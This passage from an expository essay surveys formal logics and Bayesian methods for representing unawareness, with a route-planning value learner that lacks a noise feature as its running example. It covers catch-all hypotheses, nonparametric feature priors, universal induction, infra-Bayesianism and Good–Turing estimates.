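Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had already published a logic in 1988 that drops the second assumption. According to Halpern and Rêgo in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, the logic attaches to each state a list of the sentences the agent is aware of. The agent implicitly knows a sentence that is true in every state it considers possible, and explicitly knows it if the sentence is also on the list. The planner's list might contain every sentence built from minutes and fuel. "A is loud or it isn't" and "A takes 20 minutes or it doesn't" are both true in every state, but only the second is on the list, so the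 planner explicitly knows only the second. The list can also represent other limits, such as which sentences an agent is able to evaluate within a given time. The model doesn't explain any of these limits, and whoever builds it has to write the list.

The lattice model of Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, which reached its journal form in 2006, gives up the first assumption. It replaces the single state space with several, ordered by how much their vocabularies can express. For what the planner knows about route A, two spaces are enough:

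| Space | State | "A takes 20 minutes" | "A is loud" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes, fuel, noise | (20, 3, 4) | true | true |
| Minutes, fuel, noise | (20, 3, 1) | true | false |
| Minutes, fuel | (20, 3) | true | neither |

A projection connects the spaces by deleting the noise entry, so both upper states project to the one lower state. The actual state is (20, 3, 4), but the only state the planner considers possible is (20, 3). "A is loud" is neither true nor false in that state, so the planner doesn't know that A is loud and doesn't know that it doesn't know this.

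The proof now fails at step 3. K(U(E)) is still empty, but in this model an empty event is labelled with the vocabulary needed to express it. Its negation contains only states from spaces with that vocabulary, here the two upper ones. The planner's state is not among them, so the planner doesn't know this negation and no contradiction arises. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, counts this as a violation of KU introspection and points out the drawback that events no longer obey ordinary Boolean logic. For example, "E" and "E, and also E or F" can be different events, because F may add new vocabulary.

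The order becomes useful when two parties are missing different things. In an example from Pram and Schipper's *Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (2025), one contractor knows of cost items *a* and *b*, and another knows of *b* and *c*. Neither vocabulary contains the other, but both lie below the space with all three items. A mediator pools the items mentioned in the bids and asks each contractor to elaborate. The first contractor's costs are 23 for *a* and 41 for *b*. Adding *c* might bring the total to 80 or 79, depending on the cost of *c*, and both totals project back to the same original bid. Pram and Schipper show that a planner who is not fully aware can still commit in advance to a property, such as choosing the efficient outcome given everything anyone has brought up. Similarly, before anyone has reported noise, the designer of a route planner could commit it to choosing the best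 route by all the features that anyone reports.

Heifetz and colleagues define an agent as aware of E if it knows E or knows that it doesn't know E. Holliday objects that this misclassifies overconfident agents. After a year of watching the user take route B, the planner in the running example is practically certain that she cares only about fuel. Suppose it also believes that it knows this. The claim is false, so the planner doesn't know it, and because the planner believes that it does, it doesn't know that it doesn't. By the definition, the planner is unaware of a hypothesis to which it gives nearly all its probability. A designer who used the definition to look for hypotheses missing from the planner's model would wrongly count this one as missing.

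### Which axiom to give up

Other critics keep ordinary state spaces and dispute the axioms. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, observe that some states in a model describe situations the analyst wants to predict, while others only specify what an agent considers possible. For example, a model of rational players who doubt each other's rationality needs states in which players are irrational, although the analyst never predicts irrationality. Fritz and Lederman argue that the three axioms are likewise plausible only for the situations the model is meant to describe, but the proof needs them to hold in every state. Their three-state model has the same pattern of possibilities as Watson's. Necessitation holds in every state, and in the one state that describes the real situation, all three axioms hold and the agent is unaware of something. Step 3 fails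 because in another state the agent knows that it is unaware of E, so K(U(E)) isn't empty.

They also prove a new impossibility result that doesn't depend on the extra states. It uses two common assumptions, that an agent aware of "not E" is aware of E, and that an agent aware of "E and F" is aware of both E and F. Suppose the agent is aware of some event E. As a set of states, E is the same as E ∩ Ω, so the agent is aware of Ω. Since Ω is "not ∅", the agent is also aware of ∅. But ∅ is the same as ∅ ∩ F for any event F, so the agent is aware of every event F.

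Fritz and Lederman respond by rejecting the assumption about conjunctions for two kinds of awareness, attending to an event and being able to conceive of it. Someone who has the concept of a sheep but not of a black hole can conceive of there being a sheep and no sheep. As a set of states, that is the same impossible event as there being a black hole and no black hole. They allow that the assumption may hold for a third kind, the ability to process a sentence. They also have doubts about plausibility, since people know there are more than four stars without attending to the question.

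Holliday objects to the second half of plausibility. Some events are unknowable for a given agent. For example, Ann can't know the event "Bob played left and Ann doesn't know it". If F is unknowable for her, then "she doesn't know F" is true in every state, so by necessitation she knows that she doesn't know F, and plausibility implies that she is aware of F. But an event's being unknowable seems no reason for her to be aware of it. Once Holliday exempts these cases, the remaining axioms are compatible with unawareness. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, revises necessitation instead.

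The theorem is still valid, but it only shows that the axioms can't all hold in every state of a standard model. Choosing a package of axioms is easier for a route planner than for people. The planner's vocabulary is a list of variables in a program, so awareness of sentences describes it most directly. A program that can process "loud and under 25 minutes" has to be able to process "loud".

### Knowing that there is something

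None of this yet gives the planner a way to represent its own gap. If its awareness depends on its vocabulary, it can't be aware of the sentence "I am unaware of whether A is loud", because the sentence contains the word "loud". What it could know is that there is something of which it is unaware. The two claims differ in where the quantifier "there is" stands:

K ∃x U(x)  (it knows that there is something it is unaware of)

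∃x K U(x)  (there is something that it knows it is unaware of)

KU introspection rules out an agent knowing that it is unaware of a specific proposition, but the agent can still know that there is something it is unaware of. Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist. The doctor knows that the oncologist is aware of helpful things that the doctor isn't, but can't say what they are.

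A small model by Fritz and Lederman shows how an agent can know that she is unaware of something without knowing this of any particular event. The model has four states, and the agent is unaware of any event that depends on a distinction she can't draw. In state 2 she can't draw the distinction between states 3 and 4, in state 3 between 2 and 4, and in state 4 between 2 and 3. In state 1 she can't draw any of these distinctions. She is therefore unaware of something in every state, and in state 1 she knows this because she considers all four states possible. To know it of a particular event, she would need an event that separates 2, 3 and 4 from one another. No event can do this, because each state is either inside the event or outside it, so at least two of the three must be on the same side.

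Halpern and Rêgo first presented their logic for such statements in 2006. It adds quantifiers over sentences to Fagin and Halpern's awareness lists, so "there is an *x*" means "there is a sentence *x*". These sentences can't contain quantifiers, since otherwise the truth of "every sentence is true" would depend on itself. The logic is undecidable, which means no algorithm can determine for every formula whether it is valid.

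Thomas Ågotnes and Natasha Alechina avoided this by leaving out the quantifiers. Their logic has one operator for "this agent is aware of everything" and another for "this agent is aware of everything another agent is aware of". The logic is decidable and can express the doctor's situation. But it has no variable for the missing item, so it can't describe that item, for example as having a nonzero weight.

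Halpern and Rêgo's first logic has another defect that matters more for a learner. Under the usual assumptions, an agent can't be unsure whether it is missing anything. Every state uses the same language, and the agent has the same awareness list in every state it considers possible. "I am aware of everything" is therefore true in all of those states or false in all of them, so the agent knows which. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo 2009, revised for a journal in 2013) fixes this by giving each state its own language. The planner might consider two states possible, one where nothing is missing because the language has only minutes and fuel, and one where something is missing because the language also has *q*. The planner doesn't understand *q*, which is only a label, and replacing it with another label wouldn't change what the planner knows. To allow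 for two missing features, the planner needs to consider possible a state whose language has two extra labels.

Without its quantifiers, and under standard assumptions about knowledge, this logic obeys exactly the same axioms as the lattice model. Halpern and Rêgo add that it isn't clear how to express knowledge of unawareness directly in the lattice model. They also report that Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung independently found the same defect and remedy. In Board and Chung's version, agents are aware or unaware of objects, and "there is" ranges over objects instead of sentences. Each agent can have its own view of which objects exist in each state.

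### What the planner can state

Awareness of objects suits a value learner, because a feature is naturally an object that has a weight. Let *f* range over features, let aware(*f*) mean that the planner has a variable for *f*, and let weight(*f*) be the user's weight on it. With K for explicit knowledge, the planner's statement is

K ∃*f* ( ¬aware(*f*) ∧ weight(*f*) ≠ 0 )

In words, the planner knows that there is a feature outside its vocabulary whose weight is not zero.

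Knowledge requires truth, so −minutes − 2 · fuel is incomplete. For the same reason, no pair of weights on minutes and fuel gives the user's full reward, unless the missing feature always rises and falls with those two. The planner therefore has a reason to distrust its near-certainty that the user cares only about fuel.

The statement that a feature is missing does not determine which route to take. B is better only if the missing feature outweighs A's lead of 7 points, and the statement would be equally true if that feature had a weight of 0.01, if it were scenery and favoured A, or if both routes had the same amount of it. The statement includes no probability or size, so a planner that only adds it to its model will still recommend A. Those numbers have to be estimated separately. The statement is also very likely to be true of any real user and any short list of features, so it does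 little to distinguish a good list from a bad one.

It is more useful in practice for the planner to know that *the user* is aware of a feature with non-zero weight that the planner is unaware of, because it then knows whom to ask, as the family doctor does. This stronger statement would be false if the user had never noticed any of the missing features.

### When the user answers in her own words

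Suppose the planner asks, and she says that A is loud. A lattice model requires the modeller to write down the space that contains noise, which a designer who has overlooked noise can't do. Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2026), in *Do You Know What I Mean?*, begin with two languages and assume no state space that covers both. Each statement gets two translations into the other language. The inner translation is the most general statement that implies the original, and the outer translation is the most specific statement that the original implies. In their example, one speaker describes oil prices in steps of 10 dollars and the other in steps of 100 yuan, worth 15 dollars. "Between 500 and 700 yuan" means between 75 and 105 dollars, so its inner translation is 80 to 100 dollars and its outer translation is 70 to 110 dollars.

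If the listener assigns probabilities to statements in its own language, the two translations give a lower and an upper bound on the probability of the original statement. Suppose the user says "under 25 minutes and quiet", and the planner gives "under 25 minutes" a probability of 0.8. If noise can vary independently of minutes and fuel, the outer translation is "under 25 minutes". The inner translation is a contradiction, because no consistent statement in the planner's language guarantees quiet, so the range is 0 to 0.8. For "A is loud" alone, the outer translation is a tautology and the range is 0 to 1. The planner learns nothing about A from her remark, but the width of the range shows that its language can't express what she said.

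Possibilities that a language can't express at all need different treatment. If one speaker allows for negative oil prices and the other thinks them impossible, the second has no statement general enough to cover "below 200 yuan". Guerdjikova and colleagues assign such cases a special event, written \*, which includes everything the listener can describe and possibly more. The listener can't divide \*, and it may have no negation. A planner that can only represent travel times up to two hours would need \* to translate "at least an hour, or stranded until morning", but not to translate "loud".

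Their main theorem is that translations meeting their consistency conditions exist exactly when both languages are partial descriptions of a single joint state space. The designer can therefore construct the larger space from the two languages and the translations between them, despite starting without a word for noise. But the theorem assumes the translations are given, and the planner can get the translations for a word like "loud" only from somebody who already understands it.

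## Choosing a hypothesis space that can grow

A planner's probabilities must add up to one, even if it represents the fact that some feature is missing. If it assigns all of its probability to pairs of weights on minutes and fuel, a formula that includes noise gets zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. The designer therefore has to reserve some probability for that formula before anyone has thought of it. That probability could go to a single entry for everything unlisted, an open-ended supply of unnamed features, or a list of every computable hypothesis. The designer could also use hypotheses that are meant to describe only part of the truth.

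### An entry for "something else"

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed that scientists should assign probabilities to the hypotheses people have seriously put forward, and add a catch-all hypothesis that none of these is true. According to Wenmackers and Romeijn's *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016), Shimony meant the catch-all to represent open-mindedness and advised against giving it a numerical prior. New hypotheses come out of the catch-all as people think of them. For example, the discovery of a new disease adds an explicit hypothesis about the cause of patients' symptoms (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Inductive Logic*).

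Statisticians had already argued about such a catch-all entry in a discussion published in 1962 and reposted as *The "catch-all" factor* (2015). George Barnard said that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain some data, so probabilities over hypotheses can't be made to sum to one. Leonard Savage replied that one can complete any list by adding "something else". Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else", which we need to apply Bayes' rule but don't know.

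The route planner has the same difficulty. Suppose it gives 30 per cent each to its three hypotheses (the user cares only about minutes, about minutes and fuel equally, or only about fuel) and 10 per cent to a catch-all. The user takes route B. If *x* is the probability of that choice given the catch-all, the catch-all's new probability is

0.1*x* / (0.1*x* + 0.097)

where 0.097 is the combined contribution of the three listed hypotheses. The result could be anything from 0 to 51 per cent, depending on *x*. More data can make the problem worse. If she takes B ten mornings in a row, the catch-all ends up at 99.4 per cent when *x* is 0.5 each morning, but at 1.7 per cent when *x* is 0.2.

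Savage answered that one can calculate conditionally. A thermometer reading can give a distribution for the melting point of californium if we assume it has one, even though californium might turn straight to vapour or soften like glass. In the same way, the planner can calculate that "only fuel" is about 40 times as probable as "only minutes" after one trip on B, whatever *x* is. Barnard objected that conditional probabilities from different lists aren't comparable. A probability of one third on one list and one third on another need not justify the same action. Dennis Lindley, who sided with Savage, proposed giving the unlisted hypotheses a probability ε, and said he didn't care what ε was as long as it wasn't 1. Barnard replied that the "choice of letter has an emotional significance", since ε usually stands for a small number and this probability could be anything up to 1.

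A value learner needs to know how good each option is as well as which hypotheses are probable. The planner works out A's expected lead by averaging A's lead under each hypothesis, but the catch-all doesn't specify a lead. Even if the planner knew the catch-all's probability was 51 per cent, it couldn't tell whether the missing feature favoured A or B.

### Splitting the catch-all

Wenmackers and Romeijn develop Shimony's proposal into what they call open-minded Bayesianism. They treat a hypothesis as a set of one or more probability functions over the possible evidence. The catch-all is the set of all functions that no explicit hypothesis includes. Since they put no weights on the functions in it, the catch-all gives no single probability for any piece of data.

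In the "vocal" version of their theory, the learner carries the unknown numbers along as symbols. Let τ be the catch-all's prior and *x*(E) the probability it gives to evidence E. Let *p*ᵢ be the prior of explicit hypothesis Hᵢ on the assumption that the truth is on the list. Then

P(Hᵢ | E) = (1 − τ) · *p*ᵢ · P(E | Hᵢ) / [ (1 − τ) · Σⱼ *p*ⱼ · P(E | Hⱼ) + τ · *x*(E) ]

Nobody can evaluate this expression, but the unknowns cancel in the ratio of two such posteriors. The "silent" version drops the symbols and makes every probability conditional on the explicit list. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend a hybrid, in which the learner uses the silent version until a new hypothesis arrives. The learner then splits τ into a definite prior for the new hypothesis and a smaller remainder, checks the hypothesis against the old data, and returns to the silent version. The split preserves the probability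 ratios among the old hypotheses, as the disputed rule of reverse Bayesianism requires.

Their example is a food inspector who assumes that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20 per cent chance in a careless one. She tests five dishes, and all five are positive. The probability of this is 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one, so with equal priors, carelessness is more than three million times as probable. But five positives are improbable even in a careless kitchen, so she wonders whether her test strips were contaminated. Contaminated strips would have given five positives with certainty. With equal priors again, and without any new tests, contamination is 3,125 times as probable as carelessness.

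Noise could enter the route planner's model in the same way. Under the user's true weights, B is 5 points better, so the choice model predicts that she takes it 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.9 per cent if she cares only about fuel. If a designer thinks of noise after she has taken B ten times, and gives the two hypotheses equal priors, the noise hypothesis is immediately about 470,000 times as probable as the fuel-only one.

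This works only if the planner's evidence includes noise readings. Wenmackers and Romeijn keep the space of possible evidence fixed and leave changes to it for later work. Without noise readings, a designer can separate the hypothesis "she nearly always takes B" from the catch-all, but not "she takes the quieter road", which would also apply to roads she hasn't driven. Before that split, the catch-all doesn't affect the recommendation, because in its silent phase the planner calculates as if the truth were on its list, and every hypothesis on the list ranks A first.

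### When new hypotheses never stop arriving

If a standard Bayesian learner's list of hypotheses includes the true one, its predictions for the next observation converge to the true probabilities with probability one. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, found that open-minded learners keep this guarantee once somebody has proposed the true hypothesis, provided that only finitely many further hypotheses arrive. If false hypotheses keep arriving forever, the guarantee can fail.

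The silent version fails most easily because it lets a learner give a new hypothesis any posterior. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and new hypotheses keep arriving that assign probability 1 to tails on the next toss. If the learner gives each one a posterior of 15 per cent, then each time one arrives, the learner's probability for tails will be at least 15 per cent, when the true probability is 10 per cent.

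The hybrid version can limit the total prior available to new hypotheses if the catch-all starts with a definite prior. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that this limit isn't enough to solve the problem. Their proof uses overfitting hypotheses, which someone constructs after seeing the data so that they fit it perfectly.

Suppose a learner is predicting tosses of a fair coin, and the catch-all holds half of the prior once the true hypothesis is on the list. The first new hypothesis gets half of that reserve, the second a quarter, and so on, so the tenth gets a prior of 1/2048. Suppose also that thirteen tosses have passed since the ninth arrived, and that every hypothesis on the list gave each toss a probability of one half, so the whole run had a probability of 1/8192. The tenth hypothesis fits all the past tosses exactly, giving them a probability of 1. Its posterior odds against everything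 else on the list are then at least 8192/2048, or 4 to 1. If it also gives the next toss a 90 per cent chance of heads, the learner's prediction for heads jumps to at least 82 per cent. Later hypotheses have smaller priors, but a longer wait before each one arrives can offset this, so the disruption can recur forever on any sequence of tosses.

The standard guarantee does not apply here, even though the true hypothesis keeps a fixed share of the prior throughout, because new hypotheses get credit for fitting tosses that the learner had to predict without them. Sterkenburg and de Heide remove that credit by treating a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past data exactly as well as the learner did, so its posterior on arrival equals its prior. The tenth new hypothesis would then start at about 1/2048 instead of 80 per cent or more. They prove that, with this rule and a limited reserve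 of prior probability, predictions of the next observation again converge to the truth once somebody has proposed the true hypothesis.

The repair also discards old evidence that seems good. The food inspector's five positive strips would no longer count in favour of contamination, and she would have to order more food. For the route planner, the loss may be small. Suppose that after a year of trips on B it is almost certain that the user cares only about fuel, and a designer adds the noise hypothesis at 1 per cent. Each further trip on B multiplies that hypothesis's odds by about 3.7, so its probability reaches 34 per cent after three more trips. That is enough to switch the recommendation from A to B, because B is ahead by 5 points under the noise hypothesis, while A is ahead by only 1 under "only fuel".

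Sterkenburg and de Heide leave open whether the repaired learner's long-range predictions also converge. They also don't model when a learner should accept a new hypothesis or where it would come from, so their theorem doesn't help if nobody proposes noise as a hypothesis.

### An unlimited supply of features

A Bayesian nonparametric prior lets a model's complexity grow with the data. The one most relevant to missing features is the Indian buffet process. *The Indian Buffet Process* (Griffiths and Ghahramani, 2011) describes it as a prior for models that represent objects using a potentially infinite array of features. It is named for the image of customers choosing dishes from an endless buffet. For the route planner, the customers would be roads and the dishes would be features that a road either has or lacks.

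The first road gets a random number of features, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean α. (A Poisson distribution is a standard one for counts.) The *n*th road then gets each existing feature with probability *m*/*n*, where *m* is the number of earlier roads that have it. It also brings a Poisson number of entirely new features, with mean α/*n*. The chance that it brings at least one is

1 − *e*^(−α/*n*)

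With α = 3, this is about 26 per cent for the tenth road and 3 per cent for the hundredth. The expected total after ten roads is 8.8 features, and it grows without limit, though more and more slowly. The designer chooses α here, but one can also estimate a discovery rate from data.

This planner assigns a probability to unnamed features before anybody mentions noise, which turns some of its unawareness into ordinary uncertainty about how many features there are. Suppose the user keeps avoiding four of ten roads, and neither minutes nor fuel explains why. The planner can infer a hidden feature that those four roads share and give it a negative weight. On these ten roads, the hidden feature serves the same purpose as a noise variable. But the planner has no way to measure the feature. If the user has never driven the eleventh road, the prior probability that it has the feature is 4/11, about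 36 per cent, whether it is a motorway or a cul-de-sac. The feature might also be a mixture of noise and potholes.

Designers have also used the Indian buffet process to combine features they already had. Choi and Kim's *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) applies it to reward learning. Their work follows Levine, Popović and Koltun's *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010), which also builds reward features from a supplied collection. In Choi and Kim's method, an expert lists yes-or-no components, including everything possibly relevant to the reward, and the program joins these into composite features such as "near a red object and not near a blue one". The Indian buffet process supplies the prior over which components go into which composite, so nobody has to fix the number of composites in advance. In one simulated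 world, the method learned a reward with four composite features, where the 2010 method had produced 21.

Despite the unlimited prior, *M* components can yield at most 3^*M* composites, since each component is either required, negated or left out. With two components, such as "under 25 minutes" and "under 4 units of fuel", there are nine. None of them distinguishes a loud trip from a quiet one that takes the same time and fuel.

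Choi and Kim also tested the method on 500 taxi trips in San Francisco, over a network of 20,531 road segments. Its components were road type, speed limit, number of lanes, one-way status and the angle of each turn, and did not include noise. A composite of low speed limit and small residential street could approximate quiet on many roads, but it would wrongly classify a slow residential street next to a building site as quiet.

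### Every computable hypothesis

Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, published in 1964 and later extended by Marcus Hutter, tries to put everything on the list from the start. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, define the universal mixture as

ξ(*x*) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(*x*)

Here *x* is the sequence of observations so far and ν ranges over a class that includes every computable probability distribution over such sequences. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν, so each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior.

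Rathmanner and Hutter claim that this choice of class formally solves the problem of new hypotheses, because it already contains any reasonable hypothesis that somebody might later propose. If a practical approximation has overlooked one, the designer gives it the prior 2^(−K) and updates on all the old data as if it had been included from the beginning. This prior also deals with overfitting. A hypothesis that stores the results of 1,000 fair coin tosses normally needs about 1,000 bits, so its prior is around 2^(−1000). The fair-coin hypothesis gives those tosses a probability of 2^(−1000), so storing them gains almost nothing. Sterkenburg and de Heide's troublesome new hypotheses could get much higher priors because those depended on order of arrival rather than length.

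The claim implies that the planner's hypothesis space contained a noise formula all along. That helps only if noise affects something the planner observes. If the planner had a microphone, some programs in the mixture would relate the driver's choices to the sound level. If it had records of only minutes, fuel and choices, a program could still include a hidden property of each road, but it would have no value for that property on a road she had never driven.

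The mixture is also incomputable, which Rathmanner and Hutter call its most significant drawback. No better algorithm could fix this, because every computable learner fails on some computable sequence. One such sequence makes each observation the opposite of what the learner predicts, so every prediction is wrong. The sequence is computable because it can be generated by running the learner. Hilary Putnam made an argument of this kind in 1963. A real planner therefore has to use a smaller class of hypotheses. Context tree weighting, one of the approximations Rathmanner and Hutter discuss, efficiently averages over prediction trees up to a fixed depth, but hypotheses outside those trees are again missing. The universal theory specifies a prior for a noise formula once somebody has written it down, but that prior depends on K, which no program can compute in general.

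Another objection applies to learners that are part of the world they model. If thousands of people follow a planner's advice to take a quiet road, the road becomes busy. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out that the standard universal agent considers only computable environments but isn't computable itself, so its hypotheses don't include worlds that contain it. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein did construct a class that contains the Bayesian agents reasoning about it, but the construction is theoretical and doesn't give a practical learner.

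The most important objection for value learning is that predicting people doesn't reveal what they value. A value learner needs the part of the model that describes what the user wants, whereas Rathmanner and Hutter write that, from a purely utilitarian point of view, only predictions matter and not the models behind them. The planner could explain her trips by supposing that she dislikes noise and chooses well, or that she loves noise and reliably chooses badly. Both explanations predict that she takes B, but they imply opposite recommendations. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem, because absurd pairings of a goal with a way of choosing can be about as simple as the reasonable one. The designer has to add assumptions about how people choose, such as that they are noisily optimal.

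### Hypotheses that describe only part of the truth

All the convergence results above need the hypothesis space to contain the exact truth at some point. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in a series of essays in 2020, weakens that requirement. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it counts as true if what happens always stays within the set. A hypothesis can therefore specify some aspects of the world and leave others open. The agent evaluates each policy by its worst expected result over the set.

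If such an agent updates each distribution separately by Bayes' rule, it can abandon a plan it had judged best. Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by attaching to each distribution a number for the value expected in situations that could have arisen but didn't. The agent updates this number along with the probabilities, so its later choices agree with its original plan.

Suppose the user rates every trip, and the ratings average −42 for A and −37 for B but vary with roadworks and weather that the planner can't model. One hypothesis might be that A's expected rating on any given day lies somewhere between −45 and −26, and B's between −40 and −33. In the worst case A gets −45 and B gets −40, so the planner picks B without having a noise variable. The usual guarantee in this theory is a bound on regret, which over *T* trips is

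regret = *T* · max_route min_distribution E[rating] − total rating received

If a learning algorithm's regret grows more slowly than *T* whenever some hypothesis in its class is true, its average rating eventually gets arbitrarily close to −40 or exceeds it. The algorithm doesn't need an exact model of how ratings come about.

The designer still has to choose the sets. If the planner's only hypothesis put A's ratings between −35 and −26, the hypothesis would be false and the guarantee would not hold. If the hypothesis allowed anything from −100 to 0 for both routes, it would be true, but it would guarantee only −100 and give no reason to prefer either route. The guarantee also applies to a reward that the learner receives or can calculate. If the planner scores its own trips by −minutes − 2 · fuel, infra-Bayesianism can protect it against unexpected traffic but does not change the formula.

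Recent work has moved the theory towards concrete learning problems. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) treats repeated choices like the one between A and B, where each option has an unknown set of outcome distributions, and gives an algorithm with a regret bound for certain classes of hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) covers a much wider range of problems, including reinforcement learning with a finite table of states. Its upper and lower regret bounds don't match, and it doesn't address whether the learning can be done in reasonable computing time. Both papers study learning to act well for a given reward, and neither shows how to find a feature that the reward leaves out.

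### What a large neural network changes

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually avoid lists of features. They show people pairs of answers and train a neural network to output a number for each answer, so that the preferred one tends to score higher. The choice model is usually the same as the route planner's. The network can take in the entire text and forms its own internal features during training.

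This removes a limitation of the linear planner. If a large network had street photographs and sound recordings for each road, and the user's choices varied with noise, it could learn to penalise noise even if no one had thought of noise as a factor. Its hypothesis space is far larger than the set of paired weights on minutes and fuel, or than Choi and Kim's composites.

A larger network can't make up for information missing from its input. One that receives only minutes and fuel has to give the same score to any two trips that match on both. Even with recordings in the input, noise could be an underspecified feature, and networks that fit her past choices equally well could score a loud road differently. If every loud road in the data also had four lanes, a network might learn to penalise the number of lanes instead of the noise.

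A standard reward network also has no catch-all. It outputs a single number for route A, which doesn't indicate whether the network has accounted for everything she cares about. Training several networks and comparing their scores can reveal some of the uncertainty about underspecified features. But if none of the networks receives information about noise, they can agree closely on A and all be wrong.

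## Estimating how likely and how valuable a discovery is

A planner that reserves some probability for missing features still needs rough estimates of how likely it is to find one and how much the user would gain if it did. Without them, it can't decide whether an open question is worth her time. Counting past discoveries gives a partial estimate of the likelihood.

### Counting the kinds seen once

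Suppose the planner's designer has 40 complaints about recommended routes from many users, sorted by kind. Most are about lateness or fuel, but six kinds occur only once, including a toll, a steep hill and a level crossing. Nobody has complained about noise. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate the chance that the next observation is of a new kind, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations, which here is 6/40, or 15 per cent.

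To see why this works, suppose we pick one of the 40 complaints at random. The chance that none of the other 39 is of the same kind is 6/40, because six complaints are the only ones of their kind. If the order of the complaints carries no information, the latest complaint can be treated as a random one. The ratio therefore estimates how often a complaint is of a new kind after 39 others, and the chance after 40 is almost the same.

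The algebra gives the size of the error. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that a complaint is of kind *i*, with each complaint independent of the rest. After *N* complaints, the expected total probability of the kinds nobody has seen is

Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^*N*

The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is Σ *Np*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*N*−1). Dividing it by *N* gives

Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*N*−1)

which has one factor of (1 − *p*ᵢ) fewer. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, though with 40 complaints the excess is less than one percentage point. Chance matters more. Six is a small count, so the estimate could easily be 5 or 10 points out.

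The 15 per cent is the estimated probability that the next complaint will be of a new kind. It doesn't show how many kinds are missing, since hundreds of rare kinds or a few common ones could add up to the same probability. The estimate also depends on how the designer sorts the complaints, and would drop to 5/40, or 12.5 per cent, if the complaint about the steep hill were filed under fuel.

A rule from the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan can give a very different answer. Karni and Vierø (2014) describe it in *Awareness of Unawareness*. The 

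next observation is new with probability 1/(*N* + *t* + 1), where *t* is the number of known kinds. If the 40 complaints are of 12 kinds, that is 1/53, or about 2 per cent. A first complaint about noise would raise the Good–Turing estimate to 7/41, about 17 per cent, but lower De Morgan's to 1/55. De Morgan's rule ignores how often each kind has come up, so it would still give 2 per cent if all 12 kinds had come up at least three times, when Good–Turing would give zero.

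### When the learner's actions decide what it sees

All of this assumes that the next complaint comes from the same source as the earlier ones, but a planner's own recommendations can change the source. If it starts sending people over mountain passes, earlier complaints about valley roads are a poor guide to the complaints that follow. If users who hate noise stop using the planner, their complaints stop too, and the estimate can fall because of the gap it is supposed to measure.

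Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, give an extreme case. An imaginary tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises, as they predicted. Only skipping the ritual would show them their mistake, but given their beliefs, that would be a terrible idea. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, meaning that the agent's action is the best one given its beliefs, and what it then observes leaves those beliefs unchanged.

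A planner can end up in the same position. Suppose a user follows its advice and takes route A for a year, and the planner records only minutes and fuel. Every trip takes 20 minutes and uses 3 units of fuel, so the planner records the same kind of trip hundreds of times, and the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of seeing a new kind is zero. That is a reasonable forecast of tomorrow's record, but it doesn't predict what she would say if asked about the route. A designer should therefore keep separate counts for trip records, complaints and answers to open questions.

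Even a learner that keeps trying different things may never see anything it would count as new. In another example from Halpern and colleagues, an agent can choose left or right, and each gives a reward half the time. She believes that one gives a reward three times in four and the other half the time, but doesn't know which is which. Both of her hypotheses allow for every result she could get, so no result rules either out. She alternates between left and right forever and never considers the correct hypothesis.

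### From past surprises to future ones

A planner with no complaints to count may still have a history of corrections. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, consider what beliefs such a history justifies. They model a player who perceives only part of a game, because some of the ways it could unfold haven't occurred to her. In their logic, she can't believe that she is unaware of anything, since she is aware of everything in the part she perceives. Grant and Quiggin keep this logic and add induction, whereas Halpern and Rêgo changed theirs to avoid a similar limitation.

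They count a proposition as supported by historical induction if the player believes that it was true at some point in the past and doesn't believe that it was ever false. Suppose the designer added tolls to the planner's formula last year. The proposition "there is something the planner is unaware of" was true before then. The planner can't have found it false since, because in this logic a player can never learn that she is aware of everything. Historical induction therefore supports the proposition now.

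A person can make the same argument from other people's unawareness. In an example that Grant and Quiggin adapt from Heifetz and colleagues, a buyer who hasn't thought of a possible lawsuit negotiates to buy a firm from an owner who hasn't thought of a possible business opportunity. Each can tell that the other has missed something, which gives her some reason to suspect that she has too.

The argument doesn't give a probability, and it never weakens with time. A single surprise ten years ago supports its conclusion as well as one last week, because no observation since then could have counted against it. The Good–Turing estimate, by contrast, falls as familiar complaints accumulate.

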